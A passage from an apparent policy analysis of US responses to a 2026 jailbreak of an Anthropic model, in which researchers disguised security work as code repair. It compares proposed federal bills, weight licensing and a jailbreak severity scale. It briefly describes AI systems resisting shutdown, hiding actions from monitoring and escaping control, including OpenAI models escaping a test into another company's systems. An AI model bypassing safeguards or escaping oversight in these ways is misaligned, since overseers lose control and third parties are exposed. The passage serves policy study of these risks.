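Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One possible cause is a model's help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available. A few known software flaws would not normally meet this standard, but officials who believed Amazon had unlocked Mythos's full abilities might have argued that the company's technique did.

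The bill also excludes risks from information available in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model" (a foundation model is a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). Anthropic could have used this exclusion if the flaws in Amazon's report were already in a public database, but showing that GPT-5.5 could also find them would not have been enough. The drafters thus accepted only part of the incremental-risk argument, since developers cannot claim the exclusion by pointing to one another's models.

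If the FRONTIER Act had been law on June 12, Lutnick could still have acted that afternoon, because the bill lets him issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. If he gave no notice, he would have had to explain in writing why the danger was too urgent to allow it. The order would also have needed a timeline for compliance, criteria for lifting it and a description of any repair that would solve the problem. Congress would have received a copy within three days.

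Under the bill, Anthropic could have applied immediately to have the order lifted, and Lutnick would have had to answer by June 26. If the company had also requested a hearing that day, the provisional order would have expired by July 19 at the latest, although a final order could have replaced it. But courts ordinarily could not have reviewed the order until it became final. The actual shutdown lasted 18 days, so the bill might have led to a better explanation for it but no ruling.

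Penalties under the bill would also be easier for a company to estimate and plan for than a penalty that might apply to every answer it sends to a foreigner. If a court treated 18 days of disobedience as one continuing violation, the maximum would be $180 million. Willful violations could still lead to prison.

The bill tries to close the export-control route by becoming the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a developer's frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A future secretary might get around this by citing a different ground, as Lutnick did when he cited foreign military intelligence in his letter. The bill also allows orders about "categories of persons," so the secretary could still single out foreign nationals. Congress could fix both problems by extending the bill to any restriction based on a model's abilities and requiring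 officials to explain why a narrower order would not work.

The AI Kill Switch Act mainly covers unintended behavior by AI systems. It applies after a system has resisted a shutdown, hidden its actions from monitoring, escaped control, or caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. Tricking a model into finding software flaws does not fit any of these conditions well, so the bill would probably not have authorized the June order. But the bill does not make itself the only legal basis for such orders, so Commerce could still have sent the same letter under other authority.

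The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover the escape of OpenAI's models, which happened during a test. Yet The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* presents the bill as Congress's response to that escape. Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the models reached another company's live systems, because the bill describes testing as happening in a controlled environment. The sponsors would do better to state this explicitly in the bill.

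Of the two, the AI Kill Switch Act does more to protect continuity of service. An order must be proportionate, and the developer must notify users as far as practicable. The department must also consider graduated measures for developers to have ready, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving dependent operations to an earlier version. The Next Web criticizes the act because the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. Court review only partly addresses this concern, because a petition does not suspend the order.

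### The Senate's negotiations

In September, senators were working on a broader bill that members of both parties might introduce within a week, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a proposal to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators also wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models, and that the draft would have overridden state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Congress to let states go further than the federal minimum.

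*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that members of Congress introduced an American AI Security Act on September 18. It is unclear whether this was the bill the senators had been negotiating. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December, and any not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire.

European law already gives a regulator similar access on published terms. RUSI points out that the EU's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and appoint independent experts to help. Developers know which articles of the law apply, whereas the US government sets its threshold for early access in secret. However, RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is also their regulator.

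### Free speech and licenses for weights

A US license requirement for publishing model weights would raise a First Amendment question that an order about a hosted model mostly avoids. If publishing weights is speech, a license requirement is a prior restraint, meaning the speaker needs official permission first. American courts presume prior restraints are unconstitutional.

Rozenshtein disputes the premise in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), arguing that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mainly work as instructions for machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a limit on dangerous weights targets what they do rather than what they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code. A developer could reply that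 researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and that the research papers often released with them are clearly speech.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Speech licensing in the United States generally requires clear standards, quick decisions, prompt access to a court, and a government justification for any refusal. With these protections, a developer would know what it had to prove, and the system would be more likely to survive a lawsuit.

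The FRONTIER Act would need changes to meet these conditions. The bill counts making a model available for others to copy as deployment, so the secretary could block the publication of weights. The developer might then wait up to 45 days before a court could review the order. The exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the statute and the secretary's authority, but perhaps not a claim that a particular order violates a developer's rights. An earlier hearing before a judge would help the developer and barely slow the government, because the order could stay in force in the meantime.

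These protections would matter most for American companies that publish their models. They would do nothing about weights that Chinese companies publish, and most of the capable open models Hedlin lists are Chinese.

### An exception for evaluators

The June order did not exempt foreign testers. Congress or BIS could create a license exception for them, based on License Exception ACE but extended to cover model access. The FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment could be a starting point, since it excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation.

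A workable exception for evaluators could require them to isolate their test systems, monitor the model in real time, log its actions and report serious flaws to the developer first. These conditions would address the testing accidents of July 2026. The exception could list allied governments' institutes by name and cover private groups that meet the same security standard. It should also define the access it protects, because RUSI found no agreement on how much access evaluators need, and the EU's code of practice specifies only "appropriate access."

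Chatham House argues that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need in a shared crisis. But a license exception would not have let AISI join the tests of Mythos 5.1, since no known export rule kept it out. To prevent that kind of delay, the US government would have to agree with its allies on the order of testing, and developers would have to commit to that order.

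### Time to wind down

Stamos and his fellow signatories wanted "appropriate time given to remediate," according to Defense One, instead of a 90-minute deadline like the one in June. The right amount of time depends on what customers are doing with the model. A month's notice would be reasonable for a company using Fable 5 to draft contracts, but far too long for an account trying to break into a power grid.

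An order could separate these uses without requiring nationality checks. For example, it could require Anthropic to immediately send all software security requests to an older model and give customers 30 days to move their other work. The existing fallback to Opus 4.8 would have handled more requests, but people summarizing documents could have kept using Fable 5.

Amazon's researchers had disguised security work as ordinary code repair, so the government could fairly have objected in June that a filter that missed the disguise before might miss it again. Officials could have addressed that objection by suspending all coding until the fix was ready. This would have been a serious loss for programmers, but much narrower than a complete shutdown.

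### Scoring a jailbreak

Many of these reforms depend on someone deciding how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed a method on June 30, and said it was drafting the details with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal scores four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for.
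- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people can find or obtain the technique.

Neither Anthropic nor the government has published scores for Amazon's finding, but the public evidence allows a rough assessment. The government's column is an inference from what officials said.

| Criterion | On Anthropic's evidence | On the government's account |
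|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Low: weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit | High, if the technique opened the way to Mythos's abilities |
| Breadth | Low: it allowed one borderline kind of request | High, if it bypassed the cyber safeguards generally |
| Ease of weaponization | Low to medium: Moussouris says the researchers needed manual work to produce test scripts | High: Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable |
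| Discoverability | Medium: experts found it within about two days, but it was not widely known | Medium to high: others might think of the same disguise |

The widest disagreement is over capability gain, which the scale scores using the incremental-risk approach. An official who takes the capability-based view would object to the criterion itself, because it lowers a model's score whenever competitors release something similar. All developers could therefore release more dangerous models at the same pace without any of them scoring badly. Breadth is a factual question, which testers could have settled by also trying Amazon's technique on harder tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do.

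The scale also leaves out the chance that someone later uses a weakness revealed by a harmless jailbreak to create a harmful one. Anthropic's partners could add a criterion for this, or require developers to test every reported technique on dangerous tasks before scoring it.

The proposal does not explain how to combine the four scores. Suppose each runs from 1 to 5, and a jailbreak gets 1 for capability gain and 5 on the other three. Adding the scores gives 16 out of 20, which looks severe, while multiplying them gives 125 out of 625, which looks minor. If the capability score is right, multiplying is closer to the truth, because the jailbreak would give attackers almost nothing new even though it would be easy to find and use.

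The companies drafting the scale have a conflict of interest, because it will apply to products they make, sell or invest in. They also know the most about jailbreaks, and Amazon reported the June finding. CAISI, which already tests models for the Commerce Department, could reduce the conflict by scoring serious cases independently. Hoefer argues that the government can assess models but lacks a published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions.

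Anthropic has described its own response only for the most severe class of jailbreak. It would begin temporary fixes as soon as it confirmed that a jailbreak belonged to this class, and its example is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A government would want to act well before that point. An agreed scale could also set responses for less extreme cases, such as a repair deadline for a moderate jailbreak and a partial suspension for a severe one that nobody has yet exploited.
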